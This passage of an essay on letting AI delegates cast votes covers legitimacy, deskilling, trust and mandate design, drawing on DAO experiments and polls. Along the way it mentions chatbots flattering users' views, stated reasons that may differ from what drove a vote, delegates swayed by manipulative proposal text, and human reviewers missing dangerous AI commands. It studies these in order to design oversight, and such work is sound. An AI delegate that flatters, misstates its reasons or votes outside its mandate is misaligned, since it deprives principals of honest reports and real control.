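An AI delegate's authority doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because the answer to "what makes you boss?" is that the voter appointed it and can dismiss it. Estlund was objecting to experts ruling people who had never agreed to it, and in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) he says that some bosses are legitimate. Lavi likens appointing a delegate to hiring a lawyer, who also knows more than the client and acts only because the client has asked.

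A voter's consent allows the delegate to decide for that voter, but a vote on taxes also binds the neighbours, who didn't choose it. They have little to complain about if it casts one vote, because they already have to accept the votes of people who toss a coin or copy their spouse, and one person's delegate has no more power than those voters do. They have a better complaint if the same system casts a tenth of all votes and can decide elections. Some of them will reasonably doubt that it is neutral, given that Gemini recommended the AfD too often in Germany and several models favoured the Communists in Japan. The system then has to pass Estlund's test, and its users' consent isn't enough for that.

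The consent also has to be genuine. If a voter ticked a box four years ago and the provider has replaced the model twice since, the voter has hardly agreed to what the current model does. The right to dismiss a delegate protects only people who notice when they should use it, and many members of the German Pirate Party had apparently stopped keeping track of their delegates.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

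Danaher accepts that algorithms may decide well, but worries that people won't be able to understand or take part in the decisions. He illustrates this with Amazon warehouses that store goods wherever there is shelf space. The system is efficient and workers understand its purpose, but they can't find anything without the software. If public decisions went the same way, he argues, they would lose legitimacy, because people subject to coercive rules must be able to examine and challenge the reasons for them, not just know roughly what the system is for.

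He doubts that the obvious remedies would work. Human reviewers may be unable to follow the system, and if only specialists can follow it, the public ends up depending on them instead. Giving everyone a personal AI to explain the other algorithms would also leave most people dependent on whoever builds it. The chess example also suggests that partnerships between humans and machines work best when the human defers to the machine.

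The objection applies only weakly to a single citizen's vote, since voters don't have to explain their choices and some couldn't. It is more serious if most voters delegate, because then a law may pass without anyone being able to say why. Nobody can fully explain an ordinary majority either, but a campaigner can ask voters for their reasons and try to change their minds. An LLM will also give a reason, but that reason may not be what determined its vote.

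Danaher accepts that algorithms can improve results and might sometimes be less biased than human officials, and he doesn't conclude that people should resist them altogether. Anyone deciding whether to delegate has to weigh the loss of understanding against those gains, and that loss should count most where the principal owes others an explanation. For example, a city councillor who votes to close a school can't simply tell parents that the model recommended it.

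### Losing the skill and the habit

AI Frontiers considers the loss of people's capacity for democracy the most basic risk of AI proxies. If cars drove themselves, it might not matter that people forgot how to drive, but forgetting how to govern themselves would be much worse. Voters might also come to accept a proxy's account of their preferences and lose any convictions of their own. Enríquez and colleagues similarly warn that people who leave their opinions to LLMs may develop less coherent preferences and become less able to reason independently.

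Most voters don't study most measures now, so delegating can't make them lose the habit. That is a fair reply when the measure is an obscure shareholder proposal, but voters also need some skill to supervise a delegate. If they stop forming views, the fidelity test becomes meaningless, and if they can no longer judge a measure, they can't tell when to take the vote back.

Advice doesn't fully avoid the problem. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with the chatbot. He told it that he usually votes Republican, but not for candidates from the Make America Great Again movement, and then asked about particular issues. Johnson was exercising his own judgment, but Rafael Batista, who studies AI's influence at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select information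 that reinforces a user's existing leanings, making the user more confident but no better informed.

Voters who delegate also miss the chance to change one another's minds. Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI should help citizens deliberate but never reach conclusions for them. They cite research in which people who took part in organised discussions learned more about policy, adopted more moderate views and became more willing to accept decisions they disliked.

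They also point to experiments in which AI helped people think or talk without telling them what to conclude. In one, an LLM asked people to explain the arguments for their position and added no information. Their positions became less extreme, and they felt just as much in control as people in the comparison groups. In another, an LLM suggested politer or clearer wording during political arguments, which improved the conversations without shifting people's policy views.

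These results support using AI in discussions, but they don't show that discussion could replace delegation. Enríquez and colleagues describe deliberation as inherently slow. AI can translate, summarise and moderate for thousands of people at little extra cost, but each participant still has to put in the time, and few people would do that for 300 shareholder proposals a year. A voter could reasonably save deliberation for the few questions that depend most on values or most affect their community, and use a delegate for some of the others.

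### Many sensible steps

Danaher warns that the threat he describes "can sneak up on us", because people adopt each system for good reasons. Each vote people delegate can also strengthen the case for delegating the next one.

Suppose a voter judges school bonds correctly 70% of the time and a delegate does so 75% of the time. Delegating the bond votes looks sensible. After a few years without practice, the voter's accuracy falls to 62%, both on bonds and on similar measures such as parks and roads. The delegate is now 13 points better instead of five, so the voter delegates those measures too. Each comparison is correct at the time, but leaves out how accurate the voter would have been with continued practice. The second premise of the argument from competence has become truer, partly because the voter acted on it.

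Delegation could similarly weaken the institutions that inform voters. Some people interviewed by NPR use chatbots for minor races because those races get little news coverage. If these people stop looking for local news, newspapers will have less reason to produce it, and voters will depend more on chatbots in the next election. Campaigns that expect machines to read their material would likewise put less effort into persuading people. These effects are speculative and have not been measured, but a voter who considers only the next ballot would overlook them.

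A voter who still casts some votes personally slows the process and gets new decisions to compare with the delegate's. This can't prevent the wider change if most other people delegate everything, because newspapers need many readers to stay in business.

### Reliance and trust

People rely on a lift because it works. They trust a doctor partly for the same reason, but they also expect the doctor to care about their interests and to answer for any failure to do so. An AI delegate can earn people's reliance through its record, but it has much more trouble earning their trust because it has no career, licence or savings to lose.

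*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) addresses this gap through political theory. It argues, against Danaher, that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads the government to violate its duties to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force. This may weaken Danaher's argument, but it does little to reassure a principal, who has to find someone else who owes them these duties if the delegate does not.

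The principal can partly make up for this by testing the system far more than any person would tolerate, for example with a thousand practice votes or the same measure in five different wordings. Shulman also hopes that AI systems can be more transparent than people, so that rival parties can verify how one works. And a principal can replace an AI delegate at once, without worrying about its feelings. All of this strengthens the grounds for reliance, but it doesn't give the software a reason to behave well.

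The operator of an AI delegate can have a financial reason to misuse its clients' votes. Suppose a company could gain $2 million by steering those votes on a merger, and it thinks there is a 10% chance of getting caught. The penalty has to exceed $20 million for cheating to lose money on average. A contract that only refunds a $20 monthly subscription falls far short of that. A company with a valuable reputation might lose enough to be deterred, but a small start-up that expects to close within a year might not, however good its model is.

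Some responsibility also stays with the principal. An investment adviser remains answerable to clients for votes that software chose. A citizen casting a secret ballot answers only to conscience, which delegation may weaken. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* notes findings that delegation can lead to more selfish behaviour and even cheating. A shareholder who would hesitate to vote for cutting workers' pensions might feel less responsible after telling an agent to "maximise my return". Lavi worries similarly about voters who are asked only for opinions and carry no responsibility for the results. She thinks her system would need constitutional limits on what a majority of agents could decide.

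### Who would let an AI decide

Public attitudes toward AI look very different depending on the question. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) measures what people do, while YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) covers what they think AI should be allowed to do. Rasmussen Reports asked about handing government over to AI in *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*.

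| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,273 US adults, October 2026 | Are you using AI chatbots to find information related to the 2026 elections? | 8% yes; 40% of these want suggestions on how to vote |
| YouGov | 1,082 US adult citizens, April 2026 | Should AI "recommend how people should vote"? | 8% in favour, 73% against, 17% unsure |
| Rasmussen Reports | 1,496 likely US voters under 40, October–November 2025 | Should an advanced AI system take over most policy decisions from human lawmakers? | 41% in favour, 49% against |

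Pew's figures imply that about 3% of American adults were asking chatbots for suggestions on how to vote, though they may not have followed the advice.

In the YouGov poll, opposition to voting recommendations was almost as high as opposition to instructions for making weapons, at 76%. Respondents were much less opposed to other advice, such as on investments and finance, where 39% were in favour and 34% against. They seem to object to AI's involvement in voting specifically, rather than to AI advice on important matters.

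The Rasmussen result is hard to reconcile with this. Some of the difference may come from age, since Pew found that 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults. The question also offered a way to take power from lawmakers, so some respondents may have been expressing dislike of politicians. The Heartland Institute, an advocacy group, sponsored the poll. The proposal would also put everyone under the AI's authority, so support for it is weak evidence of how many people would appoint an AI delegate for their own vote.

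More people appear to use AI for politics than trust it on the subject. Mediafax's *Alegătorii din SUA apelează tot mai des la inteligența artificială* reports a study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. About 20% of respondents said they used AI in connection with political issues, elections or voting. Only 1% said they trusted chatbots' answers to political questions, compared with 27% for national news organisations. The 1% figure is so low that the survey may have asked respondents to pick only their most trusted source. If the figure is roughly right, many people consult chatbots about politics without trusting them, which is sensible if they check the answers.

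*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had already used AI about what they want from AI agents in general, covering 45 tasks in nine areas of life. People were more willing to automate a task if they trusted the agent, had used AI for that task before or expected to save money. They were less willing if they thought it would make their lives less fulfilling. In their own words, participants often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final say. For a vote, that would mean advice or a delegate they could overrule.

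Surveys could also separate kinds of trust. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) asks participants to rate from 1 to 10 how much they trust AI representatives to represent individual people, and asks separately about communities, organisations and worldviews. Someone might let an agent represent them but not their church or town.

People should be more willing to delegate to a more accurate system, but some evidence suggests that their willingness follows accuracy only loosely. In Mooers and colleagues' voting experiments, people delegated too often even when they knew how reliable the experts were. When they had to estimate reliability themselves, their estimates hardly changed as the experts got worse. The experts were other people, so the results may not carry over to AI.

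People may trust a chatbot more for agreeing with them than for being accurate. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which participants thought a chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and one that disagreed was biased, although the two were equally biased in opposite directions. A voter who judges a delegate this way will prefer one that never corrects the voter's mistakes. Researchers could test this by offering people delegates that vary independently in track record and in how often they agree with the person, then counting how many people hand over a real vote.

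## Setting the terms of the mandate

A principal who has tested a delegate still has to write down what it may do, and most of the terms follow from the tests. A delegate that did well on school bonds and badly on rent control can have the bonds and nothing else. For the first minimum-wage voter, the mandate could look like this:

| Clause | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjects | School bonds, parks and the minimum wage, but no candidates or changes to voting rules |
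| Values | +3 if low-paid workers gain, −5 if their employment falls by more than 2% |
| Confidence needed | Vote only if no forecast within the margin of error would change the vote |
| Otherwise | Ask the voter; if there is no reply, abstain unless a wrong vote would cost less than 0.5 points |
| Notice | Five days before voting, with the reason |
| Cancellation | At any time until the vote goes in, without explanation |
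| Record | The vote, forecast, scores, sources and model version |
| Changes | No votes with a new model until it passes the same tests |
| Expiry | After 12 months |
| Responsibility | The operator pays for any breach of these terms |

In a public election, the voter would still have to mark the ballot, so the terms of the mandate would be rules about when to copy the system's answer.

### Which votes the delegate may cast

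In *Need help with AI Delegate prototype*, Kirill asked members of the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a blockchain network, for advice on a delegate that would combine such terms. The delegate learns from a description of its owner's preferences and examples of proposals the owner liked or disliked. When a new proposal arrives, the LLM first assesses whether it is simple and low-risk enough to vote on. If so, it chooses a vote, explains the choice to its owner and submits the vote a day later unless the owner cancels. Kirill suggested using it, for example, to vote on grants under $5,000 that the owner doesn't care about.

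The $5,000 cutoff is a better rule than the LLM's own judgment of risk. Text that persuades the LLM to vote yes could also persuade it that a proposal is routine, but ordinary code can check the amount requested. The cutoff also needs a limit on the total, or someone who wants $20,000 could ask for $4,000 five times.

Vitalik Buterin's February 2026 proposal divides decisions in a similar way. According to *Personal AI Could Replace Delegates In Crypto Governance, Says Ethereum Co-Founder*, he wants each token holder to have a personal LLM trained on their writings, preferences and past decisions. It would vote on routine matters on its own and pass important or ambiguous ones to its owner. He thinks limited attention is the main obstacle to good decisions in DAOs, and that personal agents would let people keep the power they now give to a few professional delegates.

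Somebody has to define which questions are "important", and the size of a payment isn't enough to go by, since a proposal that costs nothing might change how the DAO counts votes. A principal can list such subjects in advance. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reports that Buterin warned against "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs. In his own design, the distance stays short only for the questions that reach the owner, so choosing those questions well matters a lot.

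### The referral rule

The principal can define a case as "ambiguous" when the point at which the vote flips falls within the forecast's margin of error. The first minimum-wage voter's delegate forecasts a 25% risk of job losses, and the vote flips at 37.5%. If its forecasts of this kind have been off by up to 15 points, the true risk could be between 10% and 40%. That range includes 37.5%, so the delegate returns the question to the voter. If they have been off by up to 10 points, the range is 15% to 35%, and the delegate may vote yes.

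| Voter | Vote flips at | Off by up to 10 points (15–35%) | Off by up to 15 points (10–40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (job losses scored −5) | 37.5% | Vote yes | Ask the voter |
| Second (−10) | 23.1% | Ask the voter | Ask the voter |
| Third (−27) | 10% | Vote no | Ask the voter (only just) |

The margin has to be based on the delegate's calibration record on similar questions, and it has to be wider when that record is short. Even if exactly a quarter of the events the delegate gave a 25% chance have happened, it takes about 47 such forecasts for chance error alone to fall below 12.5 points, the gap between this forecast and the first voter's flipping point.

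Uncertainty about the voter's values matters too. Suppose the delegate knows only that the first voter would score the job losses between −4 and −8. The probability at which the vote flips then ranges from 42.9% (at −4) to 27.3% (at −8). Even the narrower forecast range of 15% to 35% overlaps with that range, so the delegate should ask the voter. One question about how bad the job losses would be might settle the vote with less effort than better forecasting.

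The mandate also has to cover the case where a voter doesn't reply. Abstaining isn't always the better choice. With the wider margin, the worst case for the first voter is a 40% risk, at which a yes vote has an expected score of −0.2. At a 10% risk the score would be +2.2, so the delegate should probably vote yes. The second voter's delegate leans towards no, but if the true risk were 10%, passing the measure would be worth +1.7 to her and a no vote would be a mistake. Under the 0.5-point limit in the example mandate, the first delegate votes and the second abstains.

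If an investor's flipping points are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a delegate using a 15-point margin will refer roughly 30% of proposals back to the investor, or 90 out of 300. Reading them at five minutes each would take seven and a half hours. The investor could cap referrals at 20 a year and have the delegate send those where a wrong vote would do the most harm.

### Notice and cancellation

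Kirill's one-day notice is short, since an owner who checks messages every third day would see only about a third of the notices in time. Many votes stay open much longer. In House of Stake, where holders of the NEAR network's token vote on proposals, voting lasts 14 days, so a delegate could announce its choice on the second day and submit it on the thirteenth, leaving its owner 11 days to object. The notice should be private, because a campaign that sees it could keep rewording its arguments until the announced vote changes.

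Arbitrum has also had working AI delegates. In forum updates that began in October 2024, Event Horizon describes pooling voting power for people with few tokens and moving their voting to AI agents in early 2025. Users tell an agent what they want from the DAO. They can then preview its votes, read its reasons and override it. When another member later proposed AI delegation for Arbitrum, a reply in *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO* pointed out that Event Horizon already offered nearly all the suggested features.

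Overriding an agent could be difficult. One user failed at every attempt and asked for step-by-step instructions. The user may have misunderstood the process, but the design has a weakness either way, because people who want to vote manually still have to tell the agent how to vote. Event Horizon routed everything through agents partly to make it harder for one person to vote from many accounts. But if an agent has misread its owner's wishes or someone has tampered with it, instructing that same agent is a poor remedy.

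Shareholders who give Exxon a standing voting instruction can override it using the ordinary voting materials for a meeting, according to Jones Day's *ExxonMobil Announces First-of-its-Kind Retail Voting Program* (2025). An AI delegate's principal should have a similar way to override the delegate without going through it, and should test it once on a vote that doesn't matter.

### Vetoes that nobody uses

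The right to cancel protects only principals who look at what they are approving. On Habermolt, few users revised what their agents had submitted. Event Horizon assumes that users who let their agents keep voting are satisfied with how the agents represent them. Some surely are, but people who have forgotten about their agents also let them keep voting.

People also neglect to check on human delegates. House of Stake found that some delegates had built up substantial voting power while abstaining or hardly taking part, even though the holders could have moved their tokens.

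The best measurements of how closely people review an AI's actions come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approved 97% of the requests to run a command. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore had a research company hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They blocked the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

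The testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They added little to the automatic check. They blocked just six commands that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing these approvals with its own software, and the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing at stake. A shareholder might read a notice about a merger more carefully. But if a delegate voted wrongly on 30 of 300 proposals and its principal reviewed the votes as the testers did, the principal would catch about four of the mistakes, or one or two at the rate the testers reached late in a session.

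Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for a whole piece of work. Plans may give people more to disagree with, but they also arrive less often and concern choices that users understand. A delegate could copy this by sending one monthly list of intended votes, with the doubtful ones at the top, instead of 300 separate notices. Too many notices may also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed requests for approval or told Claude to stop asking about certain commands.

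A principal can measure their own attention in the same way. Separate software occasionally adds a deliberately wrong vote to the list and blocks it from being submitted. If the principal misses most of these votes, the veto isn't protecting them, and the delegate should keep its powers only if it has earned the right to vote alone.

For the few most important votes, the mandate can reverse the default, so that the delegate votes only after the principal confirms, though some of these votes will then go uncast. House of Stake does the opposite for its Security Council. A proposal that passes takes effect after seven days unless the council vetoes it in a public post. That suits a body that should seldom intervene, but a principal should be able to cancel their own vote without explaining why.

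### When the system changes

Event Horizon lost most of its voting power after it switched to AI agents. In September 2024, the Arbitrum DAO had lent it 7,000,000 ARB, the network's token, for a year so that small holders could vote with more weight. For the first six months, about 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal, though the project had expected thousands. Two weeks after the switch, it counted 150 voters. Some members objected that they had approved a plan to involve more people, not to have agents act for people with little interest.

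In its May 2025 *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, L2BEAT, a DAO member that had backed the original plan, asked the DAO to approve the switch and decide how much voting power the project should keep. It offered three options: all 7,000,000 ARB, 100,000 or nothing. Event Horizon supported holding the vote. Members chose 100,000, and later posts in the *Proposal to Adjust* thread record the return of the other 6,900,000. One voter complained that the DAO had never set clear objectives at the start, which made it hard to say whether the experiment had failed.

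The DAO was struggling to reach its quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid vote, and planned to lower it from 5% to 4.5%. One member warned that moving the tokens would lose 7,000,000 reliable votes and cancel about a quarter of the benefit of that change. A delegate's votes can become hard to withdraw once other people depend on them, which is another reason to start with a small amount.

A mandate should therefore specify which changes require new consent. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Shifting from Manual to Automatic* (2025) explains that the terms for Exxon's programme require the company to disclose any material change publicly. For an AI delegate, material changes include a new model, new standing instructions and a new search tool. The operator should keep the old version running until the new one has passed the same tests. If that isn't possible, the delegate should stop voting until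 then.

An expiry date covers changes that nobody announces, including changes in the principal's own views. Event Horizon's agents keep voting indefinitely, which the project considers a strength because an attacker needs more fake accounts to outvote them. But an agent whose owner left two years ago is voting on instructions that may no longer match the owner's views. American securities rules limit a proxy to one annual meeting. According to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Permits Groundbreaking Retail Shareholder Voting Program* (2025), Exxon argued that its programme respects this limit because shareholders can override the instruction at each meeting.

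That argument is weaker for an AI delegate, because its votes are harder to predict and its principal may not be reading the notices. Exxon sends shareholders an annual reminder, and another before contested board elections and major transactions if their instruction covers those. An AI delegate's mandate should go further and lapse after a year unless the principal renews it, ideally after looking at a few votes they would not have expected.

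### Who answers for a bad vote

"The AI got it wrong" could describe several failures, and the mandate should assign responsibility for each in advance. If the principal scored job losses at −5 and later wishes they had chosen −10, the mistake is the principal's. If a calibrated forecast gives job losses a 25% chance and they happen, there may have been no mistake. The operator should be responsible for switching models without notice, voting on an excluded subject or ignoring a cancellation. An investment adviser would remain answerable to clients and would have to recover any losses from the operator.

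The mandate works only if someone can find out what happened, so the delegate should give checkable reasons for each vote. A record showing a 40% risk, a score of −5 for job losses and a particular study as the main source is much more useful than a persuasive paragraph. If the study doesn't exist or the score was really −10, the principal knows what to fix.

Publishing these records helps outsiders audit the delegate but can compromise the principal's privacy. Buterin considers privacy essential and proposes cryptographic methods, such as zero-knowledge proofs, that would let an AI analyse confidential information and reveal only its decision. A DAO member could keep the full record private and publish a hash of it before the vote, so they can later show that nobody rewrote the reasons.

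### Steps of trust

A principal doesn't have to grant all these powers at once. Each step below requires more evidence than the one before.

| Step | What the delegate does | Evidence needed | Findings that reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow votes | Records a vote that nobody submits, while the principal votes separately | A written mandate and an identified version of the system | Its votes don't follow from its own forecasts and the stated values |
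| Advice | Recommends a vote; the principal decides | It predicts the principal's unseen votes better than a simple rule, and its forecasts on the subject are calibrated | Its errors favour its own views or the operator's interests |
| Votes with a veto | Announces a vote and submits it unless the principal cancels | Misleading wording doesn't sway it, it refers the right questions back, and the principal catches most planted mistakes | The principal misses most planted mistakes or cancels three votes in a row |
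| Votes alone | Votes on routine questions below a set limit | A year of votes with few justified cancellations, and an independent audit of the operator | One vote outside the mandate, an unannounced change or new signs of manipulation |

Shadow votes come first because advice would influence the principal's own votes and spoil the comparison with the delegate's. For the same reason, it makes sense to keep a random tenth of the votes for blind comparison at every later step. With 300 proposals a year, that would be 30 votes, enough to notice a sharp decline in agreement.

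The NEAR network also planned to expand AI's role in stages, but tied them to dates. NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* has AI first support human decisions, then represent people and finally organise them. It scheduled a dashboard that evaluates proposals for the end of 2025, an AI delegate for the first quarter of 2026 and, one quarter later, a "manager agent" that could add and remove members of a group. Choosing who decides is arguably a greater power than voting, and three months is very little time to learn whether the delegate works.

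The planned delegate would also have based its votes on the dashboard's evaluations, which initially cover whether a proposal is clear and complete and whether it fits NEAR's mission and priorities. Those criteria reflect the network's values, which a token holder may not share. The roadmap defers until later upgrades both personal versions of the delegate and tools for monitoring its votes and reasoning, but a token holder would need both before handing over a vote.

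The team has released an early version of the dashboard. One delegate group praised it but thought it was too early to rely on an agent with much voting power, and suggested a limit. House of Stake's plan for April to December 2026 doesn't include an AI delegate, and its website lists voting agents in the last of three phases.

Event Horizon suggested an unusual safeguard, a step between advice and real voting power. Its pool would abstain on contentious questions when it was likely to decide the result. This would let its agents build a public record without being able to swing a close vote. That record would be weak evidence of how they behave when their votes are decisive, so a DAO that later removed the restriction should raise their voting power gradually.

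Moving down a step should take less evidence than moving up. If a delegate votes on a subject the mandate excludes, its principal can return it to giving advice that day, without waiting for another 50 votes to establish a pattern. The operator can explain afterwards.
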